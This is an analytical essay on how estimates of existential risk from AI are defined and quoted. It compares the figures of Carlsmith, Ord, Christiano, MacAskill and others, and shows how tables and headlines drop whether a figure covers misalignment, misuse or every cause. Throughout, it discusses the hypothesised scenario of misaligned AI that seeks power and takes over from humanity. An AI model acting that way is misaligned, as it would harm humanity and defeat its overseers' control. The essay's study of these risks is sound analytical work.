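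Carlsmith's probabilities show where a large additional risk could come from. His first two premises both hold in 52% of the futures he considers. His third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and all three hold in 20.8% of futures. The six-premise calculation counts no catastrophes in the 31.2% where the first two hold but the third does not. Yet those are the futures in which a would-be dictator could most easily get powerful AI that obeys. If power-hungry groups caused an existential catastrophe in a tenth of them, that would add about 3 percentage points. The tenth is only an illustration, and the share would be smaller if rival groups kept each other in check.

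In June 2021 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Carlsmith to estimate existential risk from AI overall and from all sources. If the AI figure was much higher than 5%, Dai also wanted to know the other main sources of AI risk. Dai thought anyone who estimates one specific risk should give the more general figures too.

One of Dai's reasons was that people need the general figures to decide which risks to work on. Another was that some people are more optimistic than others about everything. Suppose a pessimist gives 20% to misalignment and 40% to AI as a whole, while an optimist gives 2% and 4%. Their estimates differ tenfold, but both attribute half of the risk to misalignment. A reader can only see this if each gives both figures.

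Dai's remaining reason was that an author can lower an estimate just by defining the risk narrowly, which moves some dangers into another category. The lower number may give readers a false sense of security. A case from a commenter called reallyeli shows how much can depend on the definition. In a world where anyone who takes basic precautions can build safe AI, a reckless teenager takes none and builds a misaligned APS system in a basement. The AI seeks power against its builder's wishes, so by Carlsmith's footnotes the case seems to break the third premise, and his extra point or two should cover it. If the teenager had wanted the destruction, the victims would be no better off, but the case would count as misuse and his estimate would exclude it.

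The thread contains no reply from Carlsmith to Dai. Carlsmith had partly answered the question a month earlier, when he confirmed to Belfield that there was a further risk. He also explains clearly throughout the report what he counts, so Dai's warning about false security applies less to readers who see those explanations. But even they cannot work out his total, and the report gives no rough ratio for guessing it.

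### The later versions

Other people's estimates based on the report have the same limits. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form for its reviewers, asked them to assess the argument that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. A reviewer who thought misuse was the greater danger would have had no reason to include it in the answer. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, later gave probabilities for the premises of the same argument.

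In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a text less than half as long as the original in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023). In the text's conclusion, he estimates a "greater than 10%" risk that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity against its will. The May 2022 note also concerned power-seeking AI but gave the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which is only slightly different. Carlsmith had chosen 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then, and he thought it 95% likely that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

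Carlsmith wrote the shorter version for *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The chapter's title, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", states the limit he set in 2021. He has not published a separate estimate for the causes he left out.

Thorstad, one of the book's editors, has since criticised the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which cites the 2021 report and the 2025 chapter together as one formulation of it. He criticises the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps achieve nearly all of those goals. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences establishes this thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument. If that is right, Carlsmith's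 third and fourth premises become less likely, and his estimate should fall, perhaps a long way. The risk from a ruler with obedient AI would not fall, because there the desire for power comes from the ruler.

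## How the numbers are quoted

Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has a table of 39 people's estimates. On 5 December 2026, it listed Ord at 10%, with no note about what the figure covers. The article defines P(doom) as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes from AI, so a reader would naturally take the 10% as his estimate of total AI risk, although it most likely covers only unaligned AI. Carlsmith is not in the table.

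Editors have filled the table's "Notes" column with job descriptions. Ord's note describes him as an Australian philosopher and the author of *The Precipice*. Any qualifications to the estimates are in footnotes. Thirteen of the 39 people have a footnote, and eight of these give some idea of the event, period or condition the person had in mind. The other five only comment on the size of the number, such as "Big enough to take seriously" for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

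### Seven rows and their sources

Hubinger is in the table at more than 10%. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, and Yoshua Bengio is an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute. Holden Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith wrote his report. William MacAskill is a philosopher who writes about the long-term future. Their footnotes and sources, together with Ord's book, give the following:

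| Person and figure | Cause | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 10% | Unaligned AI, on the most likely reading | Existential catastrophe | A hundred years from 2020 | None |
| Aaronson, 5–50% | Anything in which AI plays a causal role | "Doom", with the definition left open | Not stated | None stated |
| Bengio, 20% | AI, or people using it, turning on humanity | "Catastrophic" | Not stated | None stated |
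| Hubinger, >10% | AI killing people, presumably because it is misaligned | Extinction | Ten years from 2026 | None |
| Irving, 50% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Superintelligence exists |
| Karnofsky, 10–90% | Misaligned AI | AI takeover | Not stated | Very powerful AI is about a year away |
| MacAskill, 1–10% | Misaligned AI, on the most likely reading | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | None stated |

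Aaronson's figure has the widest scope of the seven. It covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI as part of the cause, which would include a cult's virus or a president with an army of obedient machines. The range is wide because the answer depends on the definition of doom. The low end is half of Ord's figure, even though Aaronson counts more causes, and the high end is five times Ord's. Readers can't tell from the two rows which of them is more worried about misaligned AI.

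Bengio's 20% estimate, from 2023, also counts people misusing AI. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that either AI or humans would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the figure, perhaps a chance that the attack would fail. Because it includes misuse, Bengio's 20% is much closer to an estimate of total AI risk than Ord's 10% is, and misuse may explain part of the difference between them.

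Irving's 50% applies only if people build superintelligence, while Ord's 10% already allows for the chance that they won't. The table makes Irving look five times as worried as Ord. A more comparable figure from Ord's calculation is the 20% chance of losing control if AI more intelligent than humanity exists, which lowers the ratio to two and a half. Even that comparison is rough, because the footnote doesn't include Irving's definition of doom.

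Hubinger's prediction is far more pessimistic than Ord's, though their rows look almost the same. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger's post on X, which put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Ord's 10% covers a hundred years and includes futures in which people survive. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.1% a year, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's yearly rate. Hubinger did not name misalignment in that sentence, but he presumably meant it, because he also warned that future systems could improve themselves beyond human control and that nobody has a clear way to align them.

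The table's 10–90% for Karnofsky comes from a 2022 post in which he wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone "highly confident" that AI takeover would or would not happen, by which he meant anyone below 10% or above 90%. The range is his view of how sure other people should be, not his own estimate. It also applies to a particular scenario, which he called a nearcast because it assumes that the technology arrives soon. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a post about Karnofsky's series, describes an imaginary company called Magma that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, using human feedback on a wide variety of tasks, and has between six months and two years to work with. Karnofsky considered this question easier than an ordinary forecast, but still "far from easy". The table also lists 10–90% for Jan Leike, an alignment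 researcher at Anthropic, with no footnote, so a reader can't tell whether the two ranges mean something similar.

The table's dates also need checking. It lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at about 5–50% on 23 May 2025, but that is the day a Wikipedia editor retrieved the source, a LessWrong interview from May 2011. A reader would mistake a figure from before the modern AI boom for a recent one.

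Ord's row has a similar problem. It is dated 8 October 2023, more than three years after *The Precipice* came out, because the editors cite an ABC News article instead of the book. The article's headline was "Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?", but Ord's 1 in 6 was his total for existential catastrophe, not extinction. An editor who checked only the headline would therefore get the outcome wrong.

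The table gives two estimates for Hinton in a single column, 10–20% labeled "all-things-considered" and more than 50% labeled "independent impression". Adding "unaligned AI" to Ord's row would clarify his estimate in the same way.

### MacAskill's 1–10% and 1–40%

MacAskill's row has no footnote or date. It comes from a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, in which Rob Wiblin asked whether MacAskill was leaving aside misaligned AI takeover because he didn't think it was likely. MacAskill said the main reason was that others had already discussed it so much, though he was also on the optimistic side. He put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at 1% to 10%.

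Wiblin had asked about takeover, although MacAskill's words alone would cover every cause. A moment later MacAskill said that takeover mattered somewhat less on his view "because it's only 10% rather than 70%", using the top of his range as the probability of takeover alone.

The rest of the interview supports the narrow reading. MacAskill goes on to describe several other ways AI could ruin the future, including mosquito-sized drones and nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's. He calls the seizure of power by a small group "human takeover" and places it "in the same ballpark of importance" as misaligned AI takeover. If the 1–10% were his total for all these dangers, misaligned AI takeover could hardly account for the whole 10%. But the ballpark remark doesn't justify doubling his figure, because one danger can be as important as another without being as likely, for instance if fewer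 people are working on it or its outcome would be worse.

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%, which is within the later range.

The other range, 1–40%, comes from MacAskill's 2025 comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an EA Forum post about his response to a book that predicts near-certain extinction. In his overall strategic picture, existential risk from AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)" and the right response is to try many partial remedies at once. He attributed much the same picture to several researchers who are less optimistic than he is, so the range has to be wide enough to include their views.

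In the same comment, MacAskill repeated the 1–10% estimate from the podcast, this time as a figure for "AI x-risk" (existential risk from AI), and added that "it depends on what exactly you mean by that". He listed human coups and concentration of power separately, as other challenges on an existential scale. Someone else in the discussion guessed that MacAskill's overall probability of AI takeover was about 5%.

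One review of the same book quotes the 1–40% passage as MacAskill's summary of his "core view". The quotation is accurate, and he did call it his picture, but a reader who had not heard the podcast could easily conclude that he puts the chance of takeover as high as 40%. That is four times the upper end of his apparent range in the podcast, though he had not changed his mind.

The 1–10% is therefore probably MacAskill's estimate for misaligned takeover alone, though he has twice used words that would cover more. If so, the Wikipedia table lists at least two misalignment-only estimates, his and Ord's, under a definition that covers everything AI might cause.

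### Where the cause drops out

The EA Forum summary that leaves the cause out of Carlsmith's figures, written by a student on a machine learning safety course, begins by describing his report as an estimate of "the level of existential risk from AI". Its title mentions power-seeking and the body explains the six premises correctly. At the end the summarizer works through the premises with different probabilities,

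0.75 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 14%

and describes this result as the probability of existential catastrophe from "misaligned, power-seeking AI". So the same summary states the cause for the student's own number and leaves it out for Carlsmith's. Someone who read only the opening would have no reason to suspect that Carlsmith had set misuse aside.

A question on another forum asks about Ord's "likelihood of human extinction due to AI", but his 1 in 10 is for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. Readers who think it covers every AI cause will underestimate his total for AI, and those who think it covers only extinction will overestimate how likely he considers extinction. One answer quotes three passages from *The Precipice*, on the margin of error, the even chance of AI that outperforms humans, and how little evidence separates 1 in 10 from 1 in 100. None mentions extinction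 or misalignment, so even a careful reader of the answer could make both mistakes.

Sometimes people quote a number without naming the cause of the risk because everyone in the discussion already has it in mind. One EA Forum user suggested a rule of thumb, based partly on Ord's figure, that people who accept the classic arguments about AI should put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at around 10%, and people who reject those arguments but still expect AI to become very powerful should put it at about 1%. The classic arguments are mainly about misaligned AI. The 10% fits Ord well as an estimate of that danger, but as a total for AI it leaves almost nothing for terrorists and dictators. Someone could also entirely reject the arguments about misalignment and still put the risk from dictators far above 1%.

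Other people quote Ord precisely, giving the cause, the outcome and the period. Soon after *The Precipice* came out, one forum contributor asked for a stronger case that alignment problems have a more than 10% chance of ending badly. When somebody suggested Ord's book, the contributor replied that Ord argued only for a 10% probability of "existentially bad outcomes from misalignment". The contributor added in a footnote that Ord's figure was for the next century, so the implied probability over all time was at least somewhat higher.

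An estimate of AI risk from all causes can also be mistaken for an estimate of misalignment risk. Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe* describes a future in which alignment fails, and a machine-written summary of the page cites expert estimates of "5-14.4% median/mean extinction risk by 2100". Both values match a 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the researchers were asked about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from AI advances in general, within a hundred years. The summary omits disempowerment and shortens the period, and readers will assume that the figures are for misalignment because the page is about misalignment.

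The reviewer who quoted MacAskill's 1–40% makes a similar mistake with the same survey. The reviewer defines P(doom) as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, puts it at 2.6%, and compares this with a 5% median among AI experts and with Ord's "about 10%". Ord's number is a fair comparison because it covers the same cause, though the reviewer doesn't mention what it covers. Comparing 2.6% with the survey median is unfair because some of the researchers' 5% may be for misuse or war.

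These examples show that even people who know the subject can quote Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates without saying that they cover only misalignment, and that an accurate quotation doesn't take much space. There are only a handful of examples, most of them from forums whose readers already follow the subject, so they can't show how often people misquote the estimates.

### Headlines and lists

News reports drop different qualifications. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and drew over 110 million views. Hubinger gave his "more than 10%" figure while publicly supporting Coxon. Axios introduced its report on the affair with odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for an AI catastrophe, as if they were all estimates of the same risk. On the same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)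 said that experts worry about two broad paths, people weaponizing extremely powerful AI and people losing control of it. Someone who read both articles would learn of the two dangers but not which of them the percentages cover.

Outlook India gives Hubinger's estimate three times in one article, each time as more than 10%. The summary at the top calls it "extinction risk" and gives no date. The first sentence describes it as the chance of AI "killing humans", without specifying all humans. The full quotation, which includes "all humans" and "the next decade", comes third. Someone who skims the summary is unlikely to notice that the ten-year period is missing. Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI gives both the outcome and the ten-year period in one sentence, unlike Wikipedia's P(doom) table.

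A headline writer may also have several numbers to choose from. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) used Christiano's figure for a takeover in which many or most people die, while the Independent's headline on the same day used his 50% figure for a different event, "doom". The Wikipedia table lists the 50%, citing the Independent, and puts the rest in a footnote.

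Lists of P(doom) values make it hard to tell what each figure covers, because each person gets one line and the term is defined only once, at the top. PauseAI explains in its definition that people don't all mean the same thing by the term and often give no date. One draft of PauseAI's page has a note limiting Buterin's figure to takeover. In another draft, the only words under his name are "Ethereum founder", though the note may have moved elsewhere on the page. Wikipedia lists Buterin at 12%, also without a note.

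The term "P(doom)" encourages this practice. It goes back at least to 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, but it became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Ord's estimate had been published in 2020 and Carlsmith's in 2021, each with a definition of the event. An editor who adds an older estimate to a list of P(doom) values is treating it as an answer to a question its author may never have been asked.

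### Whether to stop using the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists four things the term might mean: the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after AGI arrives, or soon after superintelligence arrives. He says there are about ten more. Depending on the version, a low number may reflect optimism about alignment, or only doubt that language models can ever become AGI or that AGI would quickly become superintelligence.

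All four of King's versions are about AI killing people, so his list leaves out most of the causes and outcomes that separate Ord's figure from Aaronson's. A commenter on the post gives an example about outcomes. Alice puts P(doom) at 90%, meaning that humans will lose control of their future. Bob takes doom to mean that AI kills everyone and says 5%, but he also thinks humans have a 95% chance of losing control and accepts that as a consequence of building AI. Alice wrongly concludes from his 5% that he thinks people will almost certainly stay in control. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether building AI is worth losing control.

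King's readers also disagreed about whether P(doom) should include catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. One of them gave a made-up example with a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable catastrophe, a 15% chance that AI prevents one, and a 50% chance that humans cause one with or without AI. P(doom) is then 5% if it counts only the direct harm from AI, and at least 50% if it counts every catastrophe. If it is meant to measure the difference AI makes, AI lowers the risk by roughly ten percentage points. King agreed that this was another source of confusion, since one person might give a high number out of fear of bioterrorism and another might take it as a fear of AI.

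Some of King's criticism would apply even to a perfectly defined number. He thinks most people find explicit probabilities strange, which makes an already strange claim about AI easier to dismiss as invented. He also thinks P(doom) has become a way for people who worry about AI to show they belong to a group. With a general audience, he would say that building AI is risky and leave out the percentage.

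Other critics focus on the vagueness. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people might give the same probability when one is imagining humans "stripped for their atoms" and the other a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. These outcomes might take quite different work to prevent. A LessWrong writer who calls P(doom) a "dumb meme" reports meeting people who put theirs at about zero even though they think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity, keeping a few thousand people alive for science. The writer accepts openly vague statements such as "I'm worried about AI risk", but objects that "40%" sounds exact, so people don't think to ask what it means.

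*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that a rough number is still a quick way to find out where somebody stands. Its author would ask an employee of a leading AI company for their p(doom). An answer below 1% suggests that the person probably doesn't know the arguments, while an answer of 80% means that they and the author agree about the danger and should discuss what to do. The author accepts that people mean different things by the term and doesn't want to spread it further, but thinks it works as an opening question if the next question is "why?"

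The host of the interview show Doom Debates says that more than a third of guests put P(doom) below 10% or above 90%, or reject the question. The host found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, because their views on policy seemed to follow from those numbers. In the host's view, asking for a P(doom) yields only about one bit of information, the equivalent of a yes or no, but it is the most useful bit to have first.

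This defence works for large gaps. The Wikipedia table runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to as much as 99.999999% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Even if LeCun had counted only misalignment and Yampolskiy every possible cause, they would still disagree enormously. The defence works much less well for estimates in the middle of the range. Bengio's 20% is twice Ord's 10%, but if Ord thought all other AI dangers together were as likely as misalignment, the two would have the same total.

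The partial defence recommends citing Hinton's estimate as a reason to take the arguments seriously, but it gives the estimate as a more than 50% chance of "killing everyone on the planet". Hinton's own phrase was "the risk", which need not mean that everyone dies.

People can stop using the term P(doom) and still estimate the risks. In a discussion headed *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter's main complaint about the term is that it could mean AI takeover, human extinction, or extinction caused by takeover. The same commenter thinks that anyone working to prevent AI takeover should have a rough probability for it, and describes constantly estimating the risk under particular conditions, such as if AI systems turn out to be scheming against their developers, or if a responsible company has a three-year lead.

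## Authors who state the narrow and the wide figure

A few people have published one number for AI takeover and another for a wider range of disasters. The most detailed example is a list that Paul Christiano published in April 2023, when he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that within the same ten years humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future".

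### What Christiano's 46% contains

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build ones that share human values or care much about helping humans. He allows that this outcome might not be terrible. His 22% for takeover includes 15 points for takeover by AI systems that humans build. The other 7 points are for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later.

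Adding 22%, 20% and 46% would count some futures two or three times. The 46% divides into parts that don't overlap like this:

| What happens | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive those years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism or another cause of mass death, without a takeover | 9% | – | 9% |
| Some other irreversible mistake | – | 15% | 15% |
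| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

(A takeover could also kill most people after the ten years are up, but Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within them.)

Christiano's widest figure is 24 percentage points higher than his figure for takeover. Nine of those points are for mass death from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The other 15 are for futures in which most people live but humanity drives itself crazy, creates a permanent dystopia or makes commitments it can't undo. The 24 points would include misuse, power concentration and war, though Christiano doesn't give separate figures for them.

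Some of the 24 points may not belong in total AI risk. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI speeds up the world so much that something else kills people soon afterwards, and he says he wouldn't call that dying "from AI". If a war broke out over a weapon that AI had helped invent a few years early, he might count it in the 46% without blaming AI. His total for AI risk, as he defines it, is therefore somewhere between 22% and 46%.

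He is also much less confident in the wide figure than in part of the narrow one. Only the 15% for AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that. On the other questions he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". He asked readers to treat all the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

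One commenter put the chance of humanity irreversibly ruining its future at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's estimate of the same thing was closer to 20% than to 50%, which would be a fourfold difference. Christiano's list showed that their estimates differed by less than a factor of two, though neither had changed their mind. Apparently, even people who follow the subject closely had mistaken his narrow figure for his wide one.

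Another commenter asked whether the numbers assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. Christiano replied that they were "all-things-considered estimates" that took those efforts into account. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that humans build AI that takes over at about 50% instead of 15%, though he warned that "no effort" is hard to define. Christiano's "about 50%" could therefore refer to the chance of any kind of irreversible mistake, allowing for efforts to prevent it, or to the chance of takeover alone if nobody made such efforts.

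### The 50% in the headlines

Christiano says he wrote the list largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on the Bankless podcast. Fortune and the Independent put two figures from the podcast in their headlines six days after the list came out, so the explanation was already public when the 50% for "doom" spread.

TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* also put the 50% in its headline, attributing it to one of ChatGPT's creators. The hosts had asked Christiano about the "doom scenario" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Readers who see "doom" next to Yudkowsky's name will probably take the 50% as the chance that AI wipes people out. Christiano's closest estimate to that is 11%, for most humans dying because of a takeover.

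The headlines took Christiano's total for a narrow figure, which made him sound far more worried about an AI takeover than he was. The reverse usually happens to Ord's 1 in 10, which is taken for a total. A reader who saw only the headline numbers, 50% for Christiano and 10% for Ord, would think Christiano considered a takeover five times as likely as Ord did. Christiano's takeover figure is 22%, and Ord's, on the most likely reading, is 10%.

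The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a subtler version of the problem. It quotes Christiano's 20% for most humans dying and his 46%, but omits his 22% for takeover and has an ellipsis where he divides the 20% by cause. The quotation is accurate, and the page defines p(doom) broadly enough to allow it. But because the book is about misaligned superintelligence, a visitor will naturally attribute all the deaths to that, while Christiano attributes nearly half of them to something else.

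At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the whole sentence, but its opening omits the condition and says that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's sentence gives no such period, and his estimate was for the most reckless course, so a coin flip is closer to the worst odds than the best.

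### A wider outcome with the same cause

In the same lecture, Christiano also gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year misalignment stops people from living normally. He included people who were dead, enslaved or suffering from what he called collateral damage. His 10% for the next year comes from an interview about a week later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he first confirmed to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he meant AI taking over or disempowering humanity.

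The 20% is about twice the 10%, and 46% is about twice 22%, but this is a coincidence. Both of the 2026 figures cover only the risk from misalignment, not the risk from terrorists or dictators. The larger one also includes less serious outcomes, such as a failed takeover that shuts down a country's banks and power stations for months.

Two months earlier, Christiano's (2026) *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* had put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures "all-things-considered", but they are for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", so they exclude misuse by people who remain in control of their AI. The rise from 4% to about 10% seems to reflect a change of mind rather than a change of scope. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced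 in about a month.

Doubling the 15% might overstate Christiano's total for the next three years, even though his widest figure in 2023, 46%, was about double his takeover figure. Much of what the 46% added, such as a permanent dystopia or a society that slowly loses its mind, could take most of the ten years he allowed for it. A three-year limit might exclude a large part of that risk but much less of the risk of a fast takeover.

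### The same takeover risk with a smaller total

One reply to the 2023 list gave a breakdown of its own. The commenter guessed that people were somewhat more likely to solve alignment before an AI could take over the world than the other way round, 60% to 40%. Misuse, mainly through new weapons, got a 10% chance of being existentially bad. The commenter then set aside 33% for the possibility that whatever happens doesn't fit any of these categories, which leaves 67% to divide:

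- Takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%
- Misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%
- Neither: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 36%

The commenter puts the total probability of doom at 31%, the sum of 24% for takeover and 7% for misuse. Christiano's takeover figure is almost the same, at 22%, but other causes add 24 points to his total. The commenter attributes most of this gap to their own belief that the world is "really robust" and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano agreed that the world is fairly robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that nothing forces people to correct.

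The commenter's 33% for futures that fit no category complicates the comparison. If half of those futures turned out to be catastrophes, the commenter's total would be about 47%, slightly above Christiano's. Christiano's list has no such category. The commenter had read Christiano's numbers before writing their own, and suspected that the two sets were similar mostly because explicit probabilities are so uninformative on this subject.

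### The reviewer's 2.6% and 8%

The reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who put P(doom) at 2.6% gave a separate figure of "maybe about 8%" for other ways in which AI could be used to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. Since the two figures cover different risks, they can be added, which gives between 10 and 11%.

The 2.6% comes from five steps. The reviewer gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail too. There is then a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it is able to kill or disempower everyone:

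0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Most of the optimism comes from the two steps about alignment, which together leave only a 9% chance that superintelligent agents, if people build them, are dangerously misaligned. A dictator could still use aligned AI, so it is consistent to put the risk from misalignment at 2.6% and the risk from deliberate use of AI three times as high.

The reviewer claims to be "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the question. That may be true if P(doom) covers only misalignment, but including the other 8% brings the reviewer's figure to about twice the 5% median among AI experts that the review cites.

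Even the larger figure leaves out some existential risks. The reviewer thinks that most of the value humanity stands to lose would be lost in futures without extinction or takeover that are still much worse than they could have been. Some of these futures would count as existential catastrophes on Ord's definition, but the reviewer gives no probability for them.

### When only one figure exists

Dario Amodei's best-known estimate was wide from the start. In a 2023 podcast interview, he gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, combining the risk that a model itself goes wrong with the risk that people, organizations or countries misuse it. CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe* gives the full range in the text but only the top of it in the headline. Amodei did not divide the range by cause, so readers cannot work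 out his figure for misalignment from it.

Amodei's other statements don't clarify which risks his figure covers. Fortune (2023) reports that in July 2023 he guessed things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. In 2025, he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really, really well. That leaves no chance of a future that is only fairly good, so he was probably expressing a general level of worry rather than adding up separate dangers. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) describes the question he was answering as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", which is narrower than his answer. He also told the interviewer that he hated the term P(doom).

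The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave a narrow figure without a wide one, and labeled it properly. In September 2022 it offered large prizes for arguments that would change its estimates about AI. One estimate was a 15% chance of "misalignment x-risk" if people develop AGI by 2070, which it defined as humanity going extinct or drastically curtailing its potential through loss of control of AGI. The announcement also named concentration of power as a serious danger, but the 15% did not include that risk and the Future Fund gave no separate probability for it.

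MacAskill's 1–10% is probably for AI takeover alone. He considers human coups about as important but has not published a figure for them. One EA Forum user gives a single-digit probability that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone, and a higher probability of extinction or disempowerment from any cause, but doesn't say how much higher.

### Why one person's ratio doesn't fit another

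Dividing each author's wide figure by the narrow one gives the following. Jacob Hilton's row uses his rough half-and-half split.

| Who | Narrow figure | Wide figure | Wide ÷ narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Christiano's list | 24%, takeover | 31%, takeover and misuse | 1.3 |
| Hilton | About half of the total | The total | About 2 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22%, takeover | 46%, any irreversible mistake | 2.1 |
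| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2.6%, misaligned AI | 10.6%, misaligned AI and other uses of AI | 4.1 |

Multiplying Ord's 10% by these ratios to estimate his total for AI gives 13% with the commenter's ratio, 21% with Christiano's and 41% with the reviewer's. The last two are impossible on Ord's own figures, because his total for all existential risks is 17%.

One problem with these ratios is that they depend on how likely each author thinks misalignment is. The reviewer's 8 points for other causes produce a ratio of 4.1 because the reviewer's misalignment estimate is so low. Added to a misalignment risk of 10%, the same 8 points would produce a ratio of 1.8. Multiplying a misalignment risk of 30% by the reviewer's ratio would give a probability above 120%. Yudkowsky puts doom above 95%, so other causes such as terrorism could add less than 5 points to his figure, however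 dangerous he thinks they are.

The ratio can also vary for one person. Christiano's ratio is 3.1 if his narrow figure is the 15% for AI systems that humans build. It is 1.8 (20% to 11%) if he counts only futures in which most people die within ten years. If his 46% varied between 33% and 66% from day to day while the 22% stayed the same, the ratio would range from 1.5 to 3.

The sample is also only four people, and they selected themselves. All of them had thought about AI risk enough to separate its causes, and three wrote on forums where misalignment is the usual subject. Someone who thinks every danger except misalignment is negligible would have a ratio close to 1, but has little reason to publish a second number, so that ratio would probably never appear in a table like this one. At the other extreme, a biosecurity expert who worries about AI-designed viruses and gives misalignment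 one chance in a thousand might have a ratio of 50, and might not think the smaller number worth mentioning.

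## Surveys that asked about one cause and about all causes

Four people who chose to publish two figures can't show how researchers in general divide the risk. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers, has asked hundreds of them about the risk from one cause and hundreds of others about the risk from all causes. Respondents gave a higher probability for the one cause, even though the risk from one cause can't be greater than the risk from all causes.

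### The paired questions

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a rate of 17%. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts covered six conferences and journals and offered $50 for taking part. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

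In both rounds, some respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances" leading to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others saw the same question with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in place of "future AI advances". In 2023 a third group answered the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and nobody saw more than one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results:

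| Cause in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

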